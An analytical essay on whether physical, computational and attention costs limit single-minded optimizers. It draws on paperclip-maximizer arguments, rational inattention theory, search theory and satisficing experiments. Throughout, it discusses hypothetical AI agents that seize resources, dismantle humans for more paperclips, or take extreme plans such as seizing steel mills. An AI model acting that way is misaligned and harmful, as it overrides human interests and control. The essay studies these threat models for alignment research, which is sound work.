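# Whether physical and computational costs keep capable agents from single-minded optimization

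## What is single-minded optimization, and how could costs limit it?

Single-minded optimization is the pursuit of one goal by an agent that gives no weight to anything else. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for the sake of their results: a person, an animal, a company, some computer programs. Economists and AI researchers describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by that measure, where likelier outcomes count for more. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, writes the choice as

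$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi_i \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi_i]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of plans open to the agent, $U_k$ is its utility function and $\pi_k$ is the plan it adopts. The formula has no separate term for effort, energy or time. They can matter in two ways: as something the agent dislikes spending, which belongs in $U_k$, or as a limit on what it can do, which shrinks $\Pi$.

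The standard example of single-minded optimization is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers might build one by making a big mistake in its goal system. The machine would then turn the Earth, and later growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* gives it a utility function linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so the billionth clip adds as much utility as the first if both last equally long. Such a goal is open-ended, meaning that the machine can always do better with more resources.

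Goals that sound modest can also be open-ended. According to Arbital, an agent has reason to use every available joule if, for each plan, another plan uses one joule more and has higher expected utility. An agent that wants a single button to stay pressed would prefer a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999, even if the better plan burns up another star. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the same point with an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has them, it can count them again, inspect them, then check the inspection. Each test is worth much less than the one before, but if nothing else has higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and gathering resources for more tests. Bostrom wrote that this would happen "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", but real agents always incur some cost.

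### Three possible brakes

Three facts might keep a real agent from single-minded optimization: acquiring resources uses up other resources, agents can get enough of a thing (satiation), and no agent can compute everything. Each would have to affect the agent in a particular way to limit its optimization.

Resource costs can keep an agent from single-minded optimization only if the next unit of resources costs more than it is worth to the agent, and this remains true as the agent gets better at obtaining resources. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a simple model of this by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model divides a universe into regions. The agent cares about the state of some regions and can take resources from others. Only the cost of extraction restrains the agent. Highly capable agents nearly always try to extract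 resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are worth more than that cost.

Bostrom doubts that resource costs would restrain a superintelligence for long. Once an agent can build self-reproducing probes, it could colonize a large part of the observable universe with one successful launch, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the agent valued the extra resources very little. He grants that agents without such technology may often find that growth isn't worth the resources it takes, and that the same may be true of agents with similarly powerful rivals. How much resource costs restrain an agent therefore depends on its technology and its competitors, both of which can change while its goal stays the same.

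Satiation is the fall in the value of more of something as an agent gets enough of it. To work as a brake it has to cover everything the agent might do for the sake of the goal, including making sure of it and guarding it. The 32-paperclip agent has no use for a 33rd clip and still has a use for more resources. That is why Arbital asks for two properties in an agent that would take only what its task needs: goals that it can satisfy within a bounded region with bounded effort, and a penalty in its utility function for its impact on the world. The entry argues that most utility functions would lack the combination, if one imagines them as written in some simple language. That is a claim about a space of possible agents, and engineers do not pick agents from it at random. (A satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a set level and then stops looking, follows a different rule from the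 maximizer's.)

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that limits on computation would constrain a paperclip maximizer. To eliminate all obstacles, the maximizer would first have to list them, including every human being, hurricanes, rust, sunspots and burrowing rodents. The paper argues that the possible combinations are too numerous for any level of intelligence to work through, and concludes that such an AI is "astronomically unlikely" to achieve the goals that would ready it to exterminate humanity. This is a good argument against a perfect plan but a weaker one against a drastic plan, since a farmer can clear a field without listing every insect in it. Arbital allows the maximizer to be bounded and assumes only that, of two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. Bounded computation would make such an agent safe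 or modest only if the plans it failed to find were the drastic ones, which a shortage of thinking time does not guarantee.

Thinking is costly as well as limited. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites Good's theorem, a 1966 result that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. In that idealized setting, only a cost gives the agent a reason to stop learning. If information is costly, the agent may well prefer to know less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. This reduces the cost of thinking, but the animal continues to eat.

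### Three claims about what costs do

The sea squirt example shows how easily different claims about costs can be confused. Someone who says that costs restrain an agent may mean that costs make it choose less precisely, do less, or care about other things.

Limited time or higher prices can change what an agent does without changing its goals. A chess player with two minutes on the clock plays worse moves than one with two hours, but tries just as hard to win. A carmaker may build fewer cars when steel becomes more expensive, but still cares just as much about profit. An agent's other goals can also limit how far it pursues any one of them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others,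 fairness and the rule of law. He uses the example to argue that even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it to a catastrophic degree, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them.

I think this objection is sound as far as it goes, but it isn't about costs.

 

Someone who leaves a bank alone only because the vault is too thick will rob it once better drills are available, whereas an objection to robbery itself would restrain them even if the robbery were easy and carried no risk.

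An agent can also do many things without valuing them for their own sake. The computer scientist Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspects that a world devoted to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich, with interplanetary missions, large-scale science, and perhaps play and art to sustain creative thought. If a controller enforced the goal, all of these activities would be means to it, and any that stopped helping to make paperclips would be dropped. Without a controller, Arun expects machines that put a little more energy into copying themselves to take over, until paperclip production becomes vestigial. In that scenario, the goal changes because of selection among copies, not because of material costs.

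A related hope is that a maximizer would treat people well, for instance by keeping them as trading partners, because doing so would serve its goal. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* replies that for a nice plan that yields some paperclips, there is generally a nasty plan that yields more, such as taking the humans apart and replacing them with optimized machinery. There can be exceptions, since a maximizer would trade if seizure used more resources than trade, but only for as long as that remained true.

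### A worked example

Suppose an agent values $n$ paperclips at $v(n)$ and each clip costs $c$ to make, so the agent maximizes $v(n) - cn$. It makes another clip whenever the clip adds more value than it costs, and if $v$ is smooth, it stops where $v'(n) = c$.

Let the value of $n$ clips be $v(n) = 100\ln(n)$ and the cost of each clip be $c = 1$. The next clip is worth about $100/n$, which falls to the cost of making it at $n = 100$, so the agent stops there. Doubling from 50 clips to 100 adds about 69 units of value and costs 50, while doubling again to 200 adds the same 69 but costs 100.

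Now let $v(n) = n$ and $c = 0.5$. Every clip, including the millionth, adds 1 and costs 0.5, so stopping is never better and only a budget limits the agent. A cost is something the agent subtracts from what it values, while a budget is a fixed amount it cannot exceed. The table shows how many clips each agent makes at various prices and budgets.

| Cost per clip | Budget | Agent with $v = 100\ln(n)$ | Agent with $v = n$ |
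|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 200 | no stopping point |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.01 | none | 10,000 | no stopping point |

With a budget of 60 the two agents behave identically, so watching an agent with a small budget reveals little about what it would do with a large one. With a budget of 1,000 the logarithmic agent leaves 900 unspent, while the linear agent spends everything. The logarithmic agent stops at $100/c$ clips, so its stopping point rises as the cost of resources falls. If the cost per clip is constant, the linear agent makes nothing when that cost is above 1 and all it can when it is below 1. A cost per clip that rises with output would stop even the linear agent. If $n$ clips cost $n^2/1000$ in total, it stops at 500.

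A budget also differs from a cost in that an agent may have reason to raise it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general result. If a set of feasible policies $\Pi_1$ lies inside a larger set $\Pi_2$, and the old options keep their value at no extra cost, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi)$$

Adding options for free cannot lower the best value an agent can attain, but it does not always raise it. The logarithmic agent with 900 left over, for example, gains nothing from a bigger budget. In practice, acquiring options is seldom free, since it takes time and may provoke responses that make the options less valuable.

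### Where the cost comes from

The example took the cost $c$ as given. Economists usually explain such a cost as an opportunity cost, which Henderson's *Opportunity Cost* defines as the value of a resource's "next-highest-valued alternative use". If you would otherwise have stayed home and read a book, the cost of going to a movie is the ticket price plus the pleasure you would have had from reading.

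This works because the moviegoer wants more than one thing. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, made several ends a condition of economic choice, along with limited means that have alternative uses. He wrote that manna from heaven may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or save it for later, nobody could economize on it. Friedman's *Price Theory* makes a distinction that matters for the paperclip maximizer. When means are scarce but there is only one end, the problem is merely "technological". Building an engine of maximum horsepower takes only engineering knowledge, but building the "best" engine, where weight and size also count, requires judging how much power to give up for a lighter machine.

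Suppose a paperclip maximizer can turn a tonne of steel into a million clips today, or into a drill that will bring up enough ore for three million clips later. Using the steel for clips today has an opportunity cost of three million clips, so the agent builds the drill. It delays making clips but still uses the steel. If it has many uses for steel, each with diminishing returns, it divides the steel so that the last kilogram in each use yields the same number of clips. This limits how much steel goes into each use, but not the total, as long as another kilogram yields any clips at all.

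Conflicts among a paperclip maximizer's means would not restrain it. In *The Economic Point of View*, Kirzner reports an objection by the economist Rivett to the distinction between technology and economics. Rivett argued that whatever someone does for the sake of an end becomes a subordinate end, as picking up a pencil does for someone who wants to write, and that subordinate ends can conflict. The maximizer's subordinate ends can conflict too, since its mines, power plants and defenses all need steel. It settles each conflict by choosing the use that leads to more paperclips. This is economizing, but it gives the maximizer no reason to leave steel in the ground.

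The agent in the worked example stopped at 100 clips because it subtracted a cost, $c$. Unless that cost was itself a loss of paperclips, it stood for something else the agent valued, such as rest, money for other purposes, or an unmined hill. Without the cost, $100\ln(n)$ keeps rising with every clip, though ever more slowly, so the agent would make as many clips as it could, exactly like the agent with $v = n$. Its restraint came from diminishing value together with a second goal included in $c$. Human beings nearly always have such goals. Friedman conceded that hardly any problem is purely technological, because the engineer also wants to think about other things and to make the work pleasant.

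There is one exception, when expanding would leave the agent with less of what it is maximizing. A probe that uses up ten tonnes of steel and brings back eight means fewer paperclips, so a paperclip maximizer would not launch it. If all remaining ways to expand were like that, the agent would stop expanding even without a second goal. Impatience would not obviously make it stop sooner. Bostrom notes that an agent that discounts the future reduces the value of what a far-off probe uses up by the same factor as the value of what it brings back, up to a constant.

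Scarcity makes a single-goal agent prioritize among uses of its resources, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop while some use still yields more of the goal than it consumes. Yet animals stop eating, people go home from work, and computer programs end their searches. They may stop because they have other goals, because their goal can be fully met, or only because they have a budget they cannot yet raise. The difference would show once resources became easier to get or the budget grew. An agent with other goals would take more only until those goals began to suffer, while an agent with one open-ended goal and a bigger budget would use all of it.

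## What does an agent do when thinking is costly?

A chess player who is short of time plays worse moves but wants to win just as much. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, assumes that agents choose what to learn by weighing its use against the cost of attention. Researchers can use the theory to work out how much worse an agent's choices become when attention is costly, which mistakes the agent makes, and what happens when that cost falls.

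The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory of rational inattention in papers from 1998 on. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, trace it to the observation that people take in very little of the information within their reach. Sims let the agent choose what to observe, which many earlier models had fixed in advance. For example, a manager who sets prices can choose to study the market closely when demand is low and hardly at all when it is high, in which case she will make most of her pricing mistakes in good times.

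### The price of information

Subtracting the cost of attention from utility requires a unit for attention, and Sims took his from information theory. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. It equals $\log M$ for $M$ equally likely possibilities, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit if the logarithm is base 2. Mutual information is how much the entropy of one thing falls, on average, when someone learns another. In Sims's models, it is how much an observer could learn about the facts from the agent's choices. For example, if half the applicants for a job are good and the employer hires exactly those, each decision reveals one bit about whether the applicant is good, whereas hiring everyone reveals nothing.

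Attention then reduces the agent's utility by $\lambda$ times the mutual information, where $\lambda$ is the utility the agent gives up for each unit of information it processes. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* gives a reason for using mutual information. If an agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions and gives up the same amount of utility for each one, its expected loss of utility is proportional to the mutual information, provided it may ask any question.

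A second measure, KL divergence, shows how far one probability distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The departure is zero when the new behavior matches the old. If someone who used to turn left half the time now always turns left, the new behavior departs from the old by one bit. If they now turn left 73% of the time, it departs by only 0.16 bits. Mutual information measures how far the agent's behavior in each state of the world departs from its overall behavior, averaged over the states. If the agent acts the same way in every state, the mutual information is zero.

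### Deriving the choice rule

Suppose an agent must pick one of $N$ options. Option $i$ has payoff $v_i$, and the agent has beliefs about the list of payoffs $v$ but does not know it. Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability that the agent picks option $i$ when the payoffs are $v$, and let $P_i^0$ be the average of $P_i(v)$ over all the lists it thinks possible. $P_i^0$ is the option's prior probability, the chance that the agent will end up choosing it, as things stand before it has looked into anything. The agent maximizes expected payoff minus the cost of information:

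$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\sum_i P_i(v)\,v_i-\lambda\sum_i P_i(v)\log\frac{P_i(v)}{P_i^0}\right]$$

Matějka and McKay solve this with the usual calculus for constrained problems, and the steps are short.

1. Shift a little probability toward option $i$ when the payoffs are $v$. Per unit of probability, the agent gains $v_i$ and pays an extra $\lambda\log(P_i(v)/P_i^0)$ for information. (The shift also changes $P_i^0$ slightly, but the terms that this produces cancel out.)

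2. At the best plan, moving probability from one option to another cannot help. The gain minus the extra cost must therefore equal the same number, $\mu(v)$, for every option that the agent ever picks:

$$v_i-\lambda\log\frac{P_i(v)}{P_i^0}=\mu(v)$$

3. Solving for the probability gives $P_i(v)=P_i^0\,e^{(v_i-\mu(v))/\lambda}$.

4. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes $\mu(v)$ and leaves

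$$P_i(v)=\frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

The probability of an action is thus proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its utility divided by $\lambda$. When the agent cannot tell the options apart beforehand, every $P_i^0$ equals $1/N$ and these terms cancel. The formula then reduces to the multinomial logit, which economists already used to describe how consumers choose among products.

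The agent sets the prior probabilities as part of its plan, based on its beliefs and how hard information is to acquire. It may set some of them to zero.

### Two closed boxes

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth 10 units of utility and the other a prize worth 9. The agent may keep one box and has no idea which is better. With $\lambda=1$, the formula gives a probability of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{9})$, or about 73%, that it takes the better box. The table shows the results for other values of $\lambda$ and other stakes. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, each bit of information the agent processes lowers its net utility by $0.69\lambda$.

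| Payoffs | λ | Chance of taking the better box | Bits learned | Utility spent on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 10 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 10 and 9 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.999 | 0.07 |
| 100 and 90 | 1 | 99.995% | 0.999 | 0.69 |

The agent in the second row is right to accept being wrong about a quarter of the time. The plan that the formula prescribes brings 9.73 on average and costs 0.11 in thinking, for a net 9.62. Tossing a coin would bring 9.5 on average with no thinking cost. Finding out for certain would bring 10 but cost 0.69, leaving 9.31, less than the coin toss.

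The formula depends only on the ratio of payoffs to $\lambda$, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. In each of the last two rows, the agent takes the worse box about once in 22,000 tries.

Suppose the agent now starts with a hunch that the left box is better. At $\lambda=1$, if it is at least 73% sure, looking isn't worth the effort and it takes the left box. An observer might mistake this for habit or lack of interest. At $\lambda=0.1$, the agent skips looking only if it is at least 99.995% sure.

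### An imprecise agent is not a modest one

Rows with the same boxes have the same payoffs $v_i$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the agent worse at finding what it wants but doesn't change what it wants.

A cost of thinking does not have to be a second goal, although the cost that stopped the agent with diminishing returns at 100 paperclips did stand for something else it valued. A paperclip maximizer can count the cost of information in paperclips, as the number it could have made with the electricity and machine time it spends on thinking. A person who dislikes mental effort does have a second goal, but the dislike is a reason to think less, not to take less.

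The agent's mistakes also offer little protection, because they mostly occur between options of similar value. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who is unsure how good an applicant is. She chooses her information so that she rarely misses an excellent candidate or makes a terrible hire, and most of her errors involve borderline applicants. Similarly, if the boxes held 10 and 5, the agent with $\lambda=1$ would find the better one 99.3% of the time. So if a drastic plan were much better than a moderate one by the agent's own measure, and the agent had reason to look into it, the agent would usually notice the difference even if getting information took modest effort.

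An agent often needs no further information to make a choice. For example, a paperclip maximizer that is sure two factories make more clips than one, after all costs, can simply build two. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive agent never picks an option that is worse than another in every state it considers possible. They also show that when the cost of information is infinite, the agent picks the option with the highest expected payoff on its prior beliefs, even if that option is to take everything.

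### When the agent has a default

Expensive thought restrains an agent more if the agent falls back on a habit when it doesn't think. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model this case. Their agent begins with a default behavior $p_0$ and pays to change it. They assume that the cost of narrowing down to an outcome depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable outcomes cost more. Only a cost proportional to $-\log p$ fits all of this. The agent therefore maximizes

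$$\mathbb{E}_p[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where the first term is the expected utility of behaving according to $p$ and $D(p\,\|\,p_0)$ is the KL divergence from the default. Physicists would recognize the expression as a difference in free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. The best choice of $p$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

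This is Matějka and McKay's rule with $1/\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. As $\beta$ grows, the agent gets closer to maximizing perfectly, and as $\beta$ falls to zero, it sticks to its default.

The formulas match, but the prior probabilities in them mean different things. Matějka and McKay's agent works out its own and drops options that it knows to be inferior. Ortega and Braun's agent starts with a default that it did not choose, and it pays to depart from it even when it knows every payoff. That can hold it back. Suppose its default is to take a drastic action one time in a million and a mild one otherwise. At $\lambda=1$ the drastic action becomes the likelier choice once it is worth about 13.8 units more, since $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)\approx13.8$. At $\lambda=0.1$ an advantage of 1.4 units is enough. A cautious default buys a margin that shrinks in proportion to the price of information,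 and only a default probability of exactly zero would rule the action out for good. (Engineers who train language models often add a KL penalty on purpose, to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself.)

Neither formula shows how an agent with little time could follow the rule, since the sum in the denominator runs over every option. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives a procedure that avoids the sum. The agent draws an option at random from its default and accepts it with probability $e^{(U-U^*)/\lambda}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility on offer. If it rejects the option, it draws again. With the two boxes and $\lambda=1$, it always accepts the 10 when it draws it and accepts the 9 about 37% of the time, so it ends up with the 10 in 73% of cases.

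The length of this search depends on how common good options are, and hardly at all on their total number. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For $\lambda=0.01$, their formulas imply about 200 draws on average and a final utility of about 0.99, and a billion policies with the same spread would take no longer. This weakens the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a paperclip maximizer would face too many combinations to work through, since an agent can find an excellent plan among far more options than it could ever examine. But the search would be hopeless if only one plan in a billion were any good and nothing in the agent's default pointed toward it.

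### Counting red and blue balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested how well these formulas describe people, using students at New York University and Columbia. The students saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and earned more if they correctly judged how many were red from a set of possible numbers. There was no time limit and no charge for looking, so anyone could get every answer right by counting. Students could not leave early by hurrying, because everyone had to stay until the last person had finished. A few students counted, but most chose to accept some mistakes instead.

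In the experiment on incentives, 52 students had to tell whether they were seeing 49 or 51 red balls, which were equally likely. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and more points meant a higher chance of winning $40. Every student answered 50 questions at each level. Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. Dean and Neligh found no significant conflict between the behavior of 81% of the students and the general theory, in which people weigh better choices against some cost of attention. The rise in accuracy is also evidence against a fixed limit on attention, which Sims used in his 2003 model, because people already at their limit could not attend more when the reward grew.

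The specific cost function behind the formulas fit the data much worse. A $\lambda$ that fits 67% accuracy at 5 points implies more than 99.99% at 95 points. This comparison is rough because it uses an average over people with very different costs, but individuals showed the same pattern. Dean and Neligh compared pairs of reward levels within individual students, for a total of 221 comparisons. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 of them and significantly faster in 8.

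In another experiment, 54 students were told beforehand which answer was more likely, with a probability of up to 85%. Given how accurate some of them were when the odds were even, the theory implies that they should have stopped looking and always given the more likely answer. Only about 30% of that group did so, though this was a larger share than among the students who had reason to keep looking. In an experiment with 23 students, Dean and Neligh also found that students made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to the dividing line of 50. Under the formula, every number on the same side of the line should be equally easy.

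Maćkowiak and colleagues think the task partly explains the poor fit. Mutual information is a sensible measure when an agent can ask exactly the question it cares about, such as which color is more common. Someone looking at a screen full of balls cannot do that. Dean and Neligh (2023) kept both conclusions in the published version of their paper, that people adjust their attention to incentives and that a cost linear in mutual information does not describe how. These students became more precise as the stakes rose, but far more slowly than the agent with the boxes does.

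Another of their experiments shows that attention to an option can depend on what else is on offer. Each of 28 students faced two versions of a choice, in random order. One version offered a safe 50 points or a gamble that gave slightly more than 50 in one state and less in the other. It was hardly worth finding out which state they were in, and they took the gamble 28% of the time when it was the better choice. The other version added a third option, which gave 100 points in one state and nothing in the other. That made it worth finding out the state, and the students who did so sometimes discovered that the gamble was best. In this version, they took the gamble 56% of the time in the state that favored it, although its payoffs were the same in both versions. Someone who saw only the two-option version might have concluded that the students didn't care about a few extra points.

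### Paying for the reasoning itself

Chess does not quite fit rational inattention. Both players can see the whole board, so they have no hidden facts to learn about the position, but finding a good move still takes difficult reasoning.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put that cost into a theory of human thought. For a given brain and situation, they define the best strategy $h^*$ as

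$$h^*=\underset{h\in H}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

where $H$ is the set of strategies that the brain can run. The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and memory that go into one decision are not available for the next. They took the idea from artificial intelligence, where researchers call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. To use the definition, a psychologist specifies the problem that people are solving and the mental operations available to them, derives the best strategy, and checks it against what people do. If the two disagree, the psychologist revises the assumptions and tries again.

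An agent can think for longer than it should even when thinking takes time it could use to earn rewards. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Holmes and Cohen, who compared people's judgments in simple perceptual tasks with the stopping point that would earn the most reward per unit of time. People gathered too much evidence before deciding, although psychologists have often concluded that people decide too quickly.

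The utility function $u$ can be anything, including a count of paperclips. A maximizer that follows this definition would settle small questions with rules of thumb and save its computing power for the questions that affect output most. A better machine would enlarge $H$, and the maximizer would use the new strategies to pursue the same goal.

### Deciding how long to think

An agent that weighs the cost of thinking seems to need more thinking to do the weighing. Ortega and colleagues formalize this objection. Suppose the agent maximizes $U(\pi)-C(\pi)$ over its policies $\pi$ instead of $U(\pi)$, where $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating the policy. Maximizing this difference, $U'(\pi)$, is an ordinary problem of perfect optimization with its own evaluation costs $C'$, so the agent should maximize $U'-C'$ instead, and so on without end.

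Ortega and colleagues argue that deciding how to deliberate is typically a harder problem than the one below it, and in that case each further round of deliberation takes more effort than the last. The total would stay finite if the rounds shrank quickly enough. For example, if each round took a tenth as long as the one below it, an hour of thought would need less than seven minutes of thought about thought.

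Their own answer is that the agent never works out how long to think. It pursues $U$ and keeps improving its plan until it unexpectedly runs out of time and has to act on the best plan so far. An outside observer can describe the result as the best trade-off between utility and the cost of deliberation, although the agent never made such a trade-off.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that people already have most of the simple rules they need from evolution, learning and childhood development, so they can usually apply one without having to discover it on the spot. Choosing among the rules also takes some thought, and people may use further, imperfect rules of thumb for that. Maćkowiak and colleagues similarly treat rational inattention as an "as-if" model that suits repeated decisions, such as those of a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day and has learned where to look. They would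 not expect it to hold for a driver when the car in front bursts a tire and spins.

I'd give these replies different weight depending on the agent. The learned-rule account is convincing for people in familiar situations. On that account, someone who learned to decide quickly when thinking took a lot of time or effort may keep doing so for a while after it takes little. An interrupted maximizer has no such habit and, given another hour, would spend it on the same goal.

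## Does settling for "good enough" limit what an agent does?

A satisficer stops at the first option that reaches a set level, even if it has time to look for a better one, whereas an interrupted maximizer would keep looking if it had more time. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described the satisficer's way of choosing as an alternative to the usual "economic man", who knows his options, ranks all their possible results and calculates which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a choice of any complexity.

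One of Simon's examples is a homeowner who will accept $15,000 or more for a house and sorts offers only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. To the objection that any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to take or refuse the $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer will come.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a lot of work. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations, but by searching only for a clearly won position, he could examine fewer than 100. In a 1956 paper, he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

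The level that counts as good enough can change. Simon called it the aspiration level, a term from psychology, and suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He described this principle as vague, but if he was right, an agent that gets better at finding options will also become harder to satisfy, so satisficing may restrain it less.

### When stopping early is the best policy

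Search theory, the branch of economics that studies searches for jobs and prices, offers another explanation of why people stop early. If each look uses resources, a maximizer should also stop at a threshold. Simon himself worked out a version of this in an appendix, where a seller who knows how likely each future offer is should accept any offer above the price he can expect to get by waiting.

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, prove a similar result for an agent that pays a cost $\kappa$ to examine each option. If one look is enough to learn an option's value, the best policy is to stop at the first option worth more than $R$, where

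$$\int_R^\infty (z-R)\,dF(z)=\kappa$$

and $F$ is the distribution of values. The left side is the average gain from one more look for an agent that already has an option worth $R$. Below $R$ another look is worth its cost, and above $R$ it isn't.

Suppose the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of $4, so most options are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The left side is then $4e^{-R/4}$, which gives $R=4\ln(4/\kappa)$. The table shows the result for an agent with an unlimited supply of options.

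| Cost of each look | Threshold | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5.55 | 4 |
| $0.25 | $11.09 | 16 |
| $0.025 | $20.30 | 160 |
| $0.0025 | $29.51 | 1,600 |

The agent in the second row takes $12 and ignores everything else because looking further costs money, though an observer might conclude that it was content with $12. If looking cost a tenth as much, the agent would turn $12 down. Each tenfold fall in the cost raises the threshold by about $9, and if looking were free, the agent would never stop.

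Simon replied that people generally don't know the costs and probabilities this kind of argument requires. In his example, an ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change, so they can be tested.

### Forty sums on a screen

Caplin and colleagues ran such a test with undergraduates at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written out in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. The screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, with values drawn from almost the same distribution as in the example above (the experimenters capped it at $35).

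In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of what was available. They missed it 7% of the time when the options were 10 short sums, but 65% of the time when there were 40 long ones, giving up $7.12 on average in the harder case.

A second experiment, with 76 students, recorded how their selections changed as they searched. Students could change their selection whenever they liked, and the computer counted whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to keep their best find selected. For 68 of the 76, the switches were consistent with searching through the options one by one. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which students would stop searching on each type of screen. This threshold ranged from $6.36 for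 10 long sums to $15.54 for 40 short ones. Students continued below the threshold and stopped above it in about 86% of cases with short sums and 78% with long sums, compared with 50% for someone stopping at random.

So most of these students settled for good enough. Their threshold depended partly on how much work it took to evaluate an option, as search theory predicts. With 40 options on the screen, it was $10.84 for long sums and $15.54 for short ones. But it also rose with the number of options, which should make no difference under the formula. In the second experiment, the best policy was to accept less as time went on, because a late find was less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found little sign that students did this, and suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory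 and the Market*, found the opposite error. The best threshold in their experiment was constant, but people lowered theirs sharply over time.

A rule of thumb might keep an agent from searching further even when searching takes little effort. These students' rule did this only partly, since they held out for more when the sums were easier.

### The first plan that passes

A house seller who accepts an offer is done both looking and acting, but an agent that settles on a plan still has to carry it out. Suppose a satisficer wants at least a million paperclips, and the first plan it thinks of is to seize every steel mill in the country. The plan would produce enough paperclips, so the satisficer stops searching after one plan and starts seizing mills.

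The threshold sets a minimum for what a satisficer accepts, but no maximum. A student who would settle for $10 but looks first at a sum worth $30 takes the $30. A satisficer will act modestly only if modest plans come up early in its search, and the rule doesn't guarantee that. Simon wrote that when a chess player has several winning moves, it is very hard to predict which one he will choose, because there is no theory of the order in which players examine moves. In the second experiment, about half of the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was further down.

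Settling for the first plan that is good enough usually works out well for people, because they tend to think of mild plans first. A person who needs paperclips thinks of the stationery shop long before thinking of steel mills. An AI system might consider plans in a different order and settle on an extreme one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that one acceptable plan might even be for the system to turn itself into a maximizer. Settling for "good enough" includes no preference for mild plans, and aspiration-based designs for AI try to add one.

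### Exactly one million paperclips

A designer could instead make "enough" part of the goal by setting a fixed number, but the agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips still kept recounting them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same argument about an AI meant to make exactly one million paperclips, according to a summary by the philosopher John Danaher for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps maximizing the probability of success. It is therefore not a satisficer, even though its goal is limited.

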